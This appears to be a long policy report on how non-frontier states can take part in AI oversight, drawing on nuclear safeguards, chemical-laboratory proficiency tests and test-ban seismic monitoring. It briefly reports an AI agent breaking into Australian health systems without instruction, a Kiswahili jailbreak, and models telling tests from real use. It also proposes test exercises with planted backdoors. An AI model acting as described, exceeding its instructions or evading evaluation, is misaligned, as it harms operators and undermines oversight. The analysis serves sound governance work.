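The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its common reporting framework in February 2025. It lists 29 pieces of information that an incident report can contain, seven of them mandatory, so that governments can compare reports from different places. The OECD also collects incidents from news coverage. This helps governments with no monitoring of their own, but news outlets did not cover the Australian breach until Albanese announced it.

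Common reporting forms are useful only if countries agree on what to report. The OECD defines an incident by its harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. The Australian breach, in which health statistics were read but personal records were not, might count only as a hazard under that definition. American agencies have since defined a category of incident that does not require harm, and the breach clearly fits it.

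*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or controls. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so a Kiswahili jailbreak would not be a control incident however much damage it did. A country that adopted only the American definition would miss many of the cases its own police and clinics were most likely to see.

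The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A five-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI contacted Australia. However, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and the Act does not require the office to pass it on to the Australian government. It is also doubtful that the European rules cover an agent that a company uses only internally.

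The American rule followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story on 9 October. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said companies must disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but did not say how it would enforce the rule or punish companies that ignored it. According to Hoefer, the task force later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report to federal officials. The rule covers hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents.

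The voluntary practices may be more useful to other countries than the rule. They ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, separately from notifying the government, and to set up channels through which outsiders can report problems. Kenya's institute would need such a channel to report its jailbreak. American companies are currently under pressure to tell the US government about an incident in Australia or Kenya, but they seem free to decide when to tell the Australian or Kenyan government. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information and clarifying responsibilities among the remaining tasks.

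Most countries have a national cyber emergency team, and many of these teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide forum that helps them find and contact one another. OpenAI could have told the Australian Signals Directorate directly, which would probably have saved five days. These teams know how to fix a security flaw in a website, but they are less prepared to investigate why an AI agent broke in without being instructed to. They may not consider a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice their responsibility.

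### What Australia proposes, and what others could copy

In November, Australia accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the plan sound more settled than that. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027.

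The review also recommends exchanging staff with frontier companies and encouraging those companies to do research in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. Australia is a wealthy middle power whose prime minister could raise the matter with OpenAI's chief executive. Tanzania could copy the reporting law, but a developer might have less reason to take Tanzania's version seriously.

Companies may report incidents less candidly if they can be punished for what they reveal. A useful report explains what failed and when the company learned of it, and as Hoefer notes, a prosecutor would want the same information. Australia is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent certain harms. The American task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article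 on the news page of Emergent, a software company. Even if that is right, an American promise of leniency would not bind an Australian court, so a company might report fully to the American government and tell the Australian government as little as possible.

Splitting the report in two would ease this problem. Within two or three days of discovering an incident, the developer would send the affected government a short notice identifying which systems the model had reached, when, and through what flaw. The government could then find the relevant logs and fix the flaw, and the notice would contain little about who was at fault. A full explanation could follow some weeks later, with agreed limits on how prosecutors could use it. Under this arrangement, OpenAI would not have needed to finish its investigation before writing to Australia.

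A second improvement would be a shared list of one contact point per country, each staffed around the clock and with a clear rule about whom it must tell. The Network could keep the list and open it to non-members, since a country needs no testing skill to answer an urgent message. The cyber emergency team would be the natural contact in most countries, provided it passed AI cases to whichever body deals with AI.

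Governments could also promise to warn one another about AI incidents, as they did for nuclear accidents in a 1986 convention, five months after Chernobyl. The important promise would have to come from the United States and China, because developers in both countries would report to their own authorities first. Without either country, the members of the Network could still make a smaller agreement to pass on any incident report that concerned another country, including countries outside the Network, after removing trade secrets. If the EU took part, this would partly close the gap between the EU and Australia.

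### The International AI Safety Report

Warnings and incident reports cover particular models. Governments also need to know how serious AI risks are overall, and most of them cannot review thousands of technical papers. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews this research for them. Governments commissioned it after the first global AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

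More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. They include China, as well as Nigeria and Rwanda, neither of which has an AI safety institute. The panel comments on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and a team of independent experts decide what the report says. A government can therefore influence the report through its panel member but cannot veto a conclusion it dislikes.

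The report assesses existing research and includes no new model tests. Its writers have no right to see confidential test results or incident reports, so they depend on what developers and institutes choose to publish. If an institute shares a finding only with close allies, the report will probably not include it.

The second edition came out in February 2026, and the United States declined to back it. The report warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable. It also found that fewer than 10% of people used AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. These findings are useful to a government without an institute, and they come from a source that no single company or frontier state controls.

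The report's weakness is its age. Its evidence runs only to around the end of 2025, before the Australian breach and before any of the models that caused the disputes of 2026. Models' hacking skills in particular can improve a great deal between annual editions, though the report's team has helped by publishing shorter updates in between. A minister could reasonably rely on the report to decide whether to set up an emergency contact, but not whether a newly released model is safe to use in hospitals.

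### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone could apply, and the Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

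The panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. The General Assembly asked for the first report in time for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel assesses existing research and has no power to demand anything from companies or institutes. The panel covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks, but not military uses.

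The two bodies may repeat each other's work. The UN panel's main advantage is that the General Assembly approved its membership, which may make its conclusions easier to accept for the many governments that nominated nobody to Bengio's panel. The American vote against the UN panel matters less for the science, since American scientists can still serve, but it makes American agencies even less likely to volunteer unpublished evidence.

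The Geneva meeting was the first of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created at the same time as the panel. Every UN member state can take part, along with companies and researchers. The panel's report gives participants shared evidence to discuss, but the Dialogue has no confidential evidence of its own. Its official product is a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs. A second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

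States without institutes can use the Dialogue to ask for things that neither scientific body can provide, such as prompt notice of incidents or a listed contact at each frontier company. Tanzania has no seat in the Network, but it can make such requests in the Dialogue. Others may not agree to them, and a meeting of nearly 200 governments is poorly suited to settling technical details.

States without institutes can also improve the scientific bodies' reports by publishing evidence about how models behave in languages such as Kiswahili, Hausa and Amharic. Little has been published so far, and collecting this evidence does not require a frontier model or secret access. If Kenya publishes the failure rate from its Kiswahili test once the developer has fixed the fault, rather than reporting it only to the developer, both panels can use it, and so can other governments considering buying the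 model.

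## How nuclear and chemical inspectorates use states without the weapons

Governments outside the European Union mostly have to ask for information about what an AI model can do or has done. In the nuclear and chemical fields, two international bodies have legal rights to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, checks that its members have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. Most members of both bodies have never had the weapons being controlled, but they help govern the inspectorates, staff them and analyse their samples.

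### Balancing the books on nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's inspections and accounting of nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members to accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are exempt because the treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states.

A state first declares its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it, then reports what enters and leaves each plant. About once a year, the plant's operator measures all the nuclear material on site. Inspectors check the result by comparing the plant's records with the state's reports, counting and weighing containers, taking radiation readings and sending small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved the material.

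The inspectors then compare the amount that should be in the plant with the amount that is there. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount measured at the end. Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. It should have 70 kg left. If the operator measures 68.5 kg, the MUF is 1.5 kg.

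The 1.5 kg gap could arise without theft, because every measurement has some error and plutonium dust collects in pipes and filters. The glossary gives an expected standard error of 0.5% for this type of plant, which is 2 kg for the 400 kg that passed through, so a 1.5 kg gap is unremarkable. A gap of 8 kg would be four times the standard error and would need an explanation.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Inspectors also need to check some forms of material more often because they can be turned into bomb components faster. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything prepared could make the components from plutonium metal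 in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium.

Accounting works less well in very large plants. When plutonium is separated from used fuel, the expected accounting error is 1%, which is 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities, at a plant that handles 8,000 kg annually. A state could try to hide a theft within that margin. Inspectors therefore supplement the annual balance with more frequent checks, cameras and seals. Even so, the IAEA says it can offer credible assurance but not certainty.

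### What the Additional Protocol added

A balanced account also does not reveal material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a site the IAEA had visited regularly.

In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the deadline for a state to describe a new plant from 180 days before nuclear material arrived to as soon as the state decides to build. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. States that sign it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal undeclared work.

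The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA look for evidence that *all* of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without it, the agency normally vouches only for declared material. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, by around 2022 the IAEA had reached the wider conclusion for 72 countries and was still evaluating 60 others. For another 45, which had no Additional Protocol in force, it could vouch only for declared material.

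Countries with little or no nuclear material have lighter duties. A 1974 arrangement excused them from nearly all reporting and inspection. The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, and the revised version requires an initial report and lets inspectors in. A country without a reactor can therefore be a full member of the system with little effort.

### Seats on the Board of Governors

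The 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees the inspectors, appoints the agency's head with the approval of the full membership, and can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its agreement. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. The IAEA's Statute allots the seats partly by technical standing and partly by region.

| Route to a seat | Seats | Who chooses |
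|---|---|---|
| The members most advanced in nuclear technology | 10 | The outgoing Board |
| The most advanced member in each region that has none of those ten | 3 at present | The outgoing Board |
| Election within fixed regional quotas | 20 | All members |
| Election to seats that several regions share | 2 | All members |

Countries qualify for the first two rows through nuclear technology, not weapons, so countries such as Canada and Japan can qualify. Elected members need no nuclear industry. In September 2026 the IAEA's members elected eleven countries to the board for two-year terms, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news report. None of the eleven has nuclear weapons, and Angola, Honduras, Kuwait and New Zealand do not even have a research reactor.

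Agreeing on this formula was difficult. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the negotiations through the IAEA's archives. In 1956 India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that there would be no agency without the producers and that they deserved seats by right. The first Board, in 1957, had 23 members, and only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Two seats went to uranium producers, Portugal and Czechoslovakia.

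Belgium's argument worked for a time. The IAEA's present Statute has no separate seats for uranium producers, though production still counts towards which members are judged most advanced in nuclear technology. The Netherlands or Japan could make a similar argument today about the chip supply chain. A country that supplies something essential to AI should probably negotiate its place in any new body early, while others still need what it sells.

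African countries did worse at getting seats on the Board. South Africa, then under apartheid, got the seat for Africa and the Middle East on the technical test. Morocco stood for one of the open seats in 1957 and lost, despite an informal understanding that the seat would go to the region. In 1961 the members voted to add seats, but again elected no African country. As a stopgap, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The extra seats took effect in 1963.

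Some of these problems remain. Members approved a further enlargement in 1999, but it has not taken effect because too few have ratified it. Mayhew notes that twelve countries cannot get a seat because they belong to none of the Statute's regions. Conduct is also not part of the technical test. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia held a designated seat while violating Ukraine's territory, but acknowledged that the decision followed the Statute.

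### Inspectors, equipment and laboratories

The IAEA's Statute puts competence first in recruiting staff, but also requires the agency to hire from as many parts of the world as it can. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons can therefore examine plants far more advanced than any at home, and may later take that experience back. However, states can object to particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones.

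Members can also offer the IAEA services, equipment and facilities. More than twenty governments run support programmes that develop tools for inspectors. Canada and Sweden, neither of which has nuclear weapons, together developed a camera that detects the faint glow of used fuel under water. It helps inspectors tell real fuel from dummies without lifting it out of the pond.

The IAEA sends inspectors' swabs to its own laboratory near Vienna and to a network of approved laboratories in member states, including Australia, Japan and South Korea. The samples carry code numbers, so the analysts do not know which country a sample came from. Several laboratories can measure the same sample, which makes it hard for one government to falsify a result.

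AI testing already has something like the IAEA's support programmes. Britain has given other institutes its testing software, Inspect, and Singapore has given them Moonshot. But the IAEA decides when and where to use a Canadian camera, while the institutes that supplied the software for the Network's joint tests also led the work. The Network has no permanent staff of its own, but a small one could run shared tools for all members.

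### Confidential findings and intelligence from members

A company is more willing to admit inspectors who will not pass its secrets to a competitor. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from any government. Inspectors give their detailed findings to the agency and to the state they inspected. Other governments mostly see the overall conclusions and special reports on countries that cause concern, though the special reports often leak.

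The IAEA has no spies, so it relies on members for some of its leads. Its Statute lets each member judge what information would be helpful. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's Board satellite photographs of buildings that North Korea appeared to have disguised. The IAEA asked to inspect the buildings, and North Korea refused. In 2003 the agency examined documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and told the Security Council that they were forgeries. In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Iran. Inspectors later took samples at a warehouse in Tehran and found uranium particles that Iran could not satisfactorily explain.

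States implicated by the intelligence usually call it fabricated and accuse the IAEA of bias for using it. Iran has made both complaints. When the Board passed a resolution against Iran in June 2026, Iranian diplomats called the decision political and "devoid of professionalism", according to NAMPA's *IAEA Board of Governors Adopts Politicized, Unprofessional Resolution* (2026). The IAEA's best answer to such complaints is that it can test a tip with its own inspectors and laboratories. Their work supported the Israeli claim about the warehouse, and the agency's own analysts exposed the Niger documents as forgeries.

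AI institutes will face the same problem. If the American institute warned that a Chinese model was dangerous, many governments would wonder about its motives. A test of the same model by Singapore or Kenya would be more persuasive than a second American test.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

States without weapons can also inspect one another. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a uranium enrichment programme outside full international inspection, and each worried about the other's intentions. Their presidents first visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two governments set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which keeps accounts of the nuclear material in both countries and has inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

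In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, before either country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two neighbours checking each other could agree to overlook a problem, so outsiders might reasonably doubt the results. To address this, an agreement signed later that year requires the IAEA to inspect both countries as well and draw its own conclusions. The IAEA coordinates its visits with ABACC's under a protocol.

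Non-frontier states could copy this without waiting for the United States or China. Japan and South Korea, for example, could give each other white-box access to their national models for testing before release. The models are not at the frontier, so the results would reveal little about the greatest dangers. But the two countries' institutes would get practice handling another country's secrets, and could point to that record when asking an American company for similar access.

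### Blind tests for chemical laboratories

When OPCW inspectors take samples away for analysis, they send them to laboratories that have proved they can find and identify the relevant chemicals. Any member state can put forward a laboratory. To become a "designated laboratory", it needs outside accreditation of its quality controls and at least two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests. It must normally take a test every year to keep its status, and the OPCW suspends or removes laboratories that do badly.

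In each test, the laboratories receive samples containing chemicals they must identify. They have to report within 15 days of opening the samples, according to a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples, which contained seven target chemicals, and a Spanish one evaluated the answers. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants identified all seven with enough supporting data and got an A. Eight missed one and got a B, three got a C and two got a D.

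A laboratory gets no credit for a correct answer without evidence. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because its data did not adequately support any of them. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take the next test.

American, Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories took this test under the same rules as everyone else. Nigeria's food and drug agency also took it and got a B, the same grade as the Japanese army's chemical school. Kenya and Tanzania entered as trial participants, who receive no grade, so their laboratories learned how well they performed without a public failure. Kenya's laboratory earned credit for three of the seven chemicals and Tanzania's for none.

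The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, up from 24 laboratories in 21 states in 2021 (OPCW, 2021). Four of the 29 are suspended. The list does not show which four, but only the laboratories in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two have recent grades too low to qualify. Wealth and connections evidently do not protect a laboratory that performs badly.

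The system is open to every member, but some cannot afford to meet its requirements. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says that designation takes specialised infrastructure and long-term investment. Of the 29 designated laboratories, one is in Latin America, in Brazil, and none is in Africa yet, although the OPCW has run training for laboratories in both regions.

### Could AI testers qualify in the same way?

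A similar scheme could help an AI institute that has the skill to test frontier models but no reputation. An organiser would take an open-weight model and secretly give it, say, seven properties. One might be a backdoor, another a hacking skill that appears only when the model has the right tools, and a third a weakness in its refusals in one language. Institutes would get a few weeks to find them and would have to submit their logs as proof. As in the chemical tests, one institute would prepare the model and another would mark the answers, and the roles would rotate.

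The organiser could also inspect each institute's security. An institute in Nairobi or Santiago that passed both parts could show a developer independent evidence instead of its own assurances. One that failed would learn what to fix. A trial category with unpublished grades would let newcomers take part without embarrassment.

Planted properties may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so a good grade on such a test would not prove that an institute could discover a new danger. The tests would also go out of date quickly. A laboratory that can identify a nerve agent today will still find that skill useful in five years, but AI testers would need new exercises perhaps every six months. The OPCW has worked much more slowly than that. It began exercises on biological toxins in 2016, and OPCW (2026) describes its latest test, on ricin, as still a trial.

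The bigger difficulty is that a developer could still refuse a qualified institute access to its model. The OPCW's inspectors have the samples, and its director-general decides which laboratories receive them, but only the developer holds a closed AI model. Qualification would therefore need to be tied to an authority's power to require access or a developer's promise to grant it. The EU's AI Office, for example, could choose its outside experts from a list of qualified institutes. Developers could also promise to accept any institute on the list, although they could break that promise.

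Even so, this is the part of the older systems that AI institutes could most easily adopt. It needs no treaty and no agreement between the United States and China. The Network could run a first round on an open-weight model within a year and let non-members such as Tanzania and Brazil take part.

### Where the comparison with nuclear safeguards fails

Nuclear safeguards mainly apply to states without weapons. Under voluntary offers, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states each list some civil plants, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. The IAEA says one purpose of the offers was to reassure other countries that inspection would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The offers do not cover the weapons. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would examine Kenya and Canada thoroughly but see only what the United States and China chose to show, so it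 would miss most of the danger.

The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent because it applies the same rules to all its members. Russia and the United States had the largest declared stockpiles and destroyed them under international inspection, finishing in 2017 and 2023. But both governments had already decided that they could do without these weapons, and neither frontier state has decided that about advanced AI.

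Plutonium is also much easier to account for than a model. An inventory can show a loss if someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, but not if someone copies a model's weights, because the original is still there. There is no fixed quantity at which a model becomes dangerous, and any estimate of its abilities depends on how evaluators elicit them.

AI chips are closer to nuclear material because inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a kind of material balance for computing, in which a data centre records what its chips did and inspectors verify the records. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how it used 6.9 million, 300,000 are unaccounted for. The inspectors must then show that 300,000 chip-hours are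 too few for a forbidden training run.

AI inspectors would have a harder job than their nuclear counterparts. The significant quantity of plutonium is based on physics and changes little, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a given model. Developers can also spread a training run over several data centres, each of which might have only a small number of unexplained chip-hours. Chip-hours also measure only the computing used to train a model, not its capabilities.

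To learn that, countries would have to evaluate each other's models. Scher and Thiergart explain that the countries would need to be sure that they were testing the right model, that neither side could steal the other's secrets, and that the test measured what it was supposed to. Better hardware may help with the first two. The last depends on the science of evaluation, which Scher and Thiergart considered too immature in 2024 to verify many important properties. It is still especially hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, which an inspectorate would often need to do.

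Another difference is that nuclear safeguards rest on legally binding agreements, whereas most AI testing is voluntary. Treaties can still fail. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general told the Board that the conflict over Iran was having a "detrimental effect" on nuclear safeguards (IAEA (2026)). But a state that breaks a treaty at least gives others a clear reason to act, while a company that declines a voluntary test has not broken any agreement.

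### Proposals for an AI agency, and objections to them

Several people have proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need one for superintelligence, with the power to inspect the most advanced AI projects and restrict what they released. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favourably of the idea the following month. His advisory body on AI was more cautious. In its final report in 2024, it said that governments might need an institution to verify and enforce rules if the risks grew, but for now it recommended a scientific panel and a dialogue, both of which the UN has since created.

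*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. It would check whether each government had adequate AI rules and enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries chips or other essential supplies. This would give non-frontier states more influence than the IAEA's model does, since many of them have valuable markets or make goods in the AI supply chain. The threat would be hard to carry out against the United States, though, because few countries could do without American software.

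The most serious objection to any such agency is that the frontier states would not accept it, as they have refused before. In 1946 the UN created a commission to control atomic energy, including the weapons of the only country that had them. Mayhew describes six years of nearly fruitless debate over what inspectors would be allowed to see, after which the UN dissolved the commission. The IAEA succeeded partly because it asked much less of the leading powers, who shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. An agency limited to that purpose would be easier to create, but it would not restrain the two countries whose companies build the models.

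Critics also argue that an agency could spread what it was meant to control. The IAEA's founders promised help with civil nuclear power in return for inspection, and that help can have military uses. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that offered poorer countries access to advanced models in return for accepting its rules would take a similar risk. It could reduce that risk by providing access through a controlled service and keeping the model weights on secure servers.

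Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but its inspectors did not get the Additional Protocol until 40 years later. AI developers now release major models every few months, so an AI agency may need to adapt faster. It could keep its technical rules out of its founding treaty, so that experts could revise them without asking every government to ratify the change. It should keep the size of its board out of the treaty too. The IAEA wrote the number of seats into its Statute, and too few members have ratified the enlargement they approved in 1999 for it to take effect.

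## How states without nuclear weapons helped build test monitoring

A government without nuclear weapons can record a foreign underground nuclear test from its own territory, because the explosion shakes the ground in other countries too. It doesn't need the testing state's permission, as the IAEA does to inspect a plant. Sweden and Norway became so good at recording tests that their scientists helped design the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions.

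### Listening from Norway

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, partly because they disagreed about how many on-site inspections it would take to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

Norway's geology makes it a good place to record Soviet explosions. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a large seismic array there, which is a group of seismometers that work as one instrument. It had 22 clusters of sensors spread over 110 km, and Norway set up a research institute, NORSAR, to run it. Sweden had its own array at Hagfors. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how NORSAR then developed a much smaller array, NORESS, which opened in 1985 with 25 sensors spread over an area about 3 km across.

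A seismic wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different time. A computer shifts the recordings so that the wave lines up, then adds them together. The signal grows while much of the random noise cancels out, so 25 sensors can in theory make the signal five times clearer. The time differences also show which direction the wave came from, and the delay between the fast P wave and the slower Lg wave shows how far away the event was. One small site could therefore locate an event, which had previously required stations on several sides of it. In an early trial with six sensors, the median difference between the site's locations and those calculated by the whole Nordic network was 30 km, and the network's own error was often 10 to 30 km.

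In December 1988 the Soviet Union set off a small explosion in Kazakhstan, equivalent to about 200 tonnes of TNT. Ringdal and colleagues know of only two stations outside the Soviet Union that detected it automatically. Both belonged to NORSAR and were about 4,000 km away.

Norwegian recordings also helped with a dispute between the superpowers. A 1974 treaty limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some American officials believed the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. But the rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of a blast's energy than the rock in Kazakhstan, which made Soviet tests look larger. NORSAR found that Lg waves gave a more reliable estimate of yield than P waves, as the American scientist Otto Nuttli had suggested. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site. The yields were similar, but NORESS recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the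 American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one. NORSAR's Lg measurement of the Soviet explosion was consistent with the limit. This account comes from three writers who worked at NORSAR for decades and may overstate its part, since the two governments also had their own on-site measurements.

The United States paid for most of this work. When Congress ended its support for developing new arrays in 1993, NORSAR had to replace it with Norwegian money. An AI institute that relies on a frontier state for funding could face the same problem. But Norway could still receive the signals without American money because the sensors were on its soil, whereas an AI institute that loses access to a closed model can no longer test it.

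### The Group of Scientific Experts

Experts on test monitoring had met occasionally in Geneva since 1958. After a meeting in 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an Italian member's account. Sweden put the idea to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) in July 1976. Swedes chaired the group for all of its 20 years, and Ringdal was its scientific secretary. The United States and the Soviet Union took part, as did Egypt, India, Japan, Peru and other countries.

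In 1978 the group proposed a network of more than 50 stations. For every event, each station would send a few measurements, such as the wave's arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording only if another country asked for it, because full recordings were far too large for the telex links of the time. The group then tested its ideas in three worldwide trials.

| Trial | Dates | Participation | What countries exchanged | Data centres |
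|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic measurements | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| Second | April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Measurements and full recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 133 stations by the end, with 60 countries taking part | Continuous data from the main stations, recordings on request from the others | Arlington only |

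An Australian coordinated the first trial, which showed that countries needed more standardised equipment. The second, coordinated by a Canadian, showed that one data centre would work better than four. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists Kenya, Peru and Zambia among the countries whose experts presented research to the group.

The United States paid for the third trial's data centre, which had about 50 staff and cost roughly $30 million a year. Norway could not afford even one of the earlier, simpler centres. Non-nuclear states could supply stations, methods and leadership, but they relied on a nuclear power for the most expensive part.

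The group also could not make the nuclear powers want a treaty. Negotiations began only in 1994, after the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. But by then the monitoring design was largely ready, and the negotiators finished in under three years. AI institutes could likewise work out how to test models before their governments agree on any limits, though they would need to do it in much less than 18 years.

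### Two offers to monitor a halt in testing

In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania formed the Six-Nation Initiative to press the superpowers to disarm. In October 1985 they asked Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to stop testing for 12 months and offered to help arrange independent verification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). The Soviet Union had already announced a halt that summer. At a summit in Mexico in 1986, the six offered to set up and run temporary monitoring stations at the existing test sites.

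The initiative removed one excuse for refusing a halt to testing, but it could not make governments willing to accept one. The United States kept testing, so there was no joint halt to monitor. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1985), the British government doubted that anyone could adequately verify a halt even with the six countries' help, but accepted that third parties might have a role in verifying a permanent ban.

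The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, got further when it reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986. By July, American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, within about 200 km of the main Soviet test site. In return, Soviet scientists were to have stations near the US test site in Nevada. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that unilateral measures typically lack cooperative monitoring. The private stations provided some for the Soviet Union's unilateral halt to testing.

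The stations measured how well Kazakh rock carried seismic waves, which helped scientists judge what a network inside the Soviet Union could detect. They also showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign instruments in a sensitive area. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their equipment during the explosions.

NORSAR later had a similar experience with an array it set up in 1992 with a Russian institute on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway. It received the array's data by satellite for 28 years. Russia then banned the transfer of such recordings abroad, and the data stopped in September 2020. In both cases the host government could end the arrangement, just as a developer can end the voluntary access it gives an AI institute.

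### From a tremor to a bulletin

The present system, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, works in five steps.

1. Stations in about 90 countries listen for explosions. The full network will have 170 seismic stations for underground tests, 11 stations for sound in the oceans, 60 for very low-pitched sound in the air and 80 for radioactive particles or gas. Another 16 laboratories analyse radioactive samples. In February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating, according to CTBTO (2026).
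2. The stations send their data to Vienna. The 50 main seismic stations transmit continuously, while the other 120 send recordings when the data centre asks for them. The centre now receives about 36 gigabytes a day.
3. Software works out which signals belong to the same event. It divides the globe into a grid and, for each point, calculates when waves from an event there would reach each station. If enough stations recorded a wave at the right time, the software reports an event. NORSAR developed this method in 1989.
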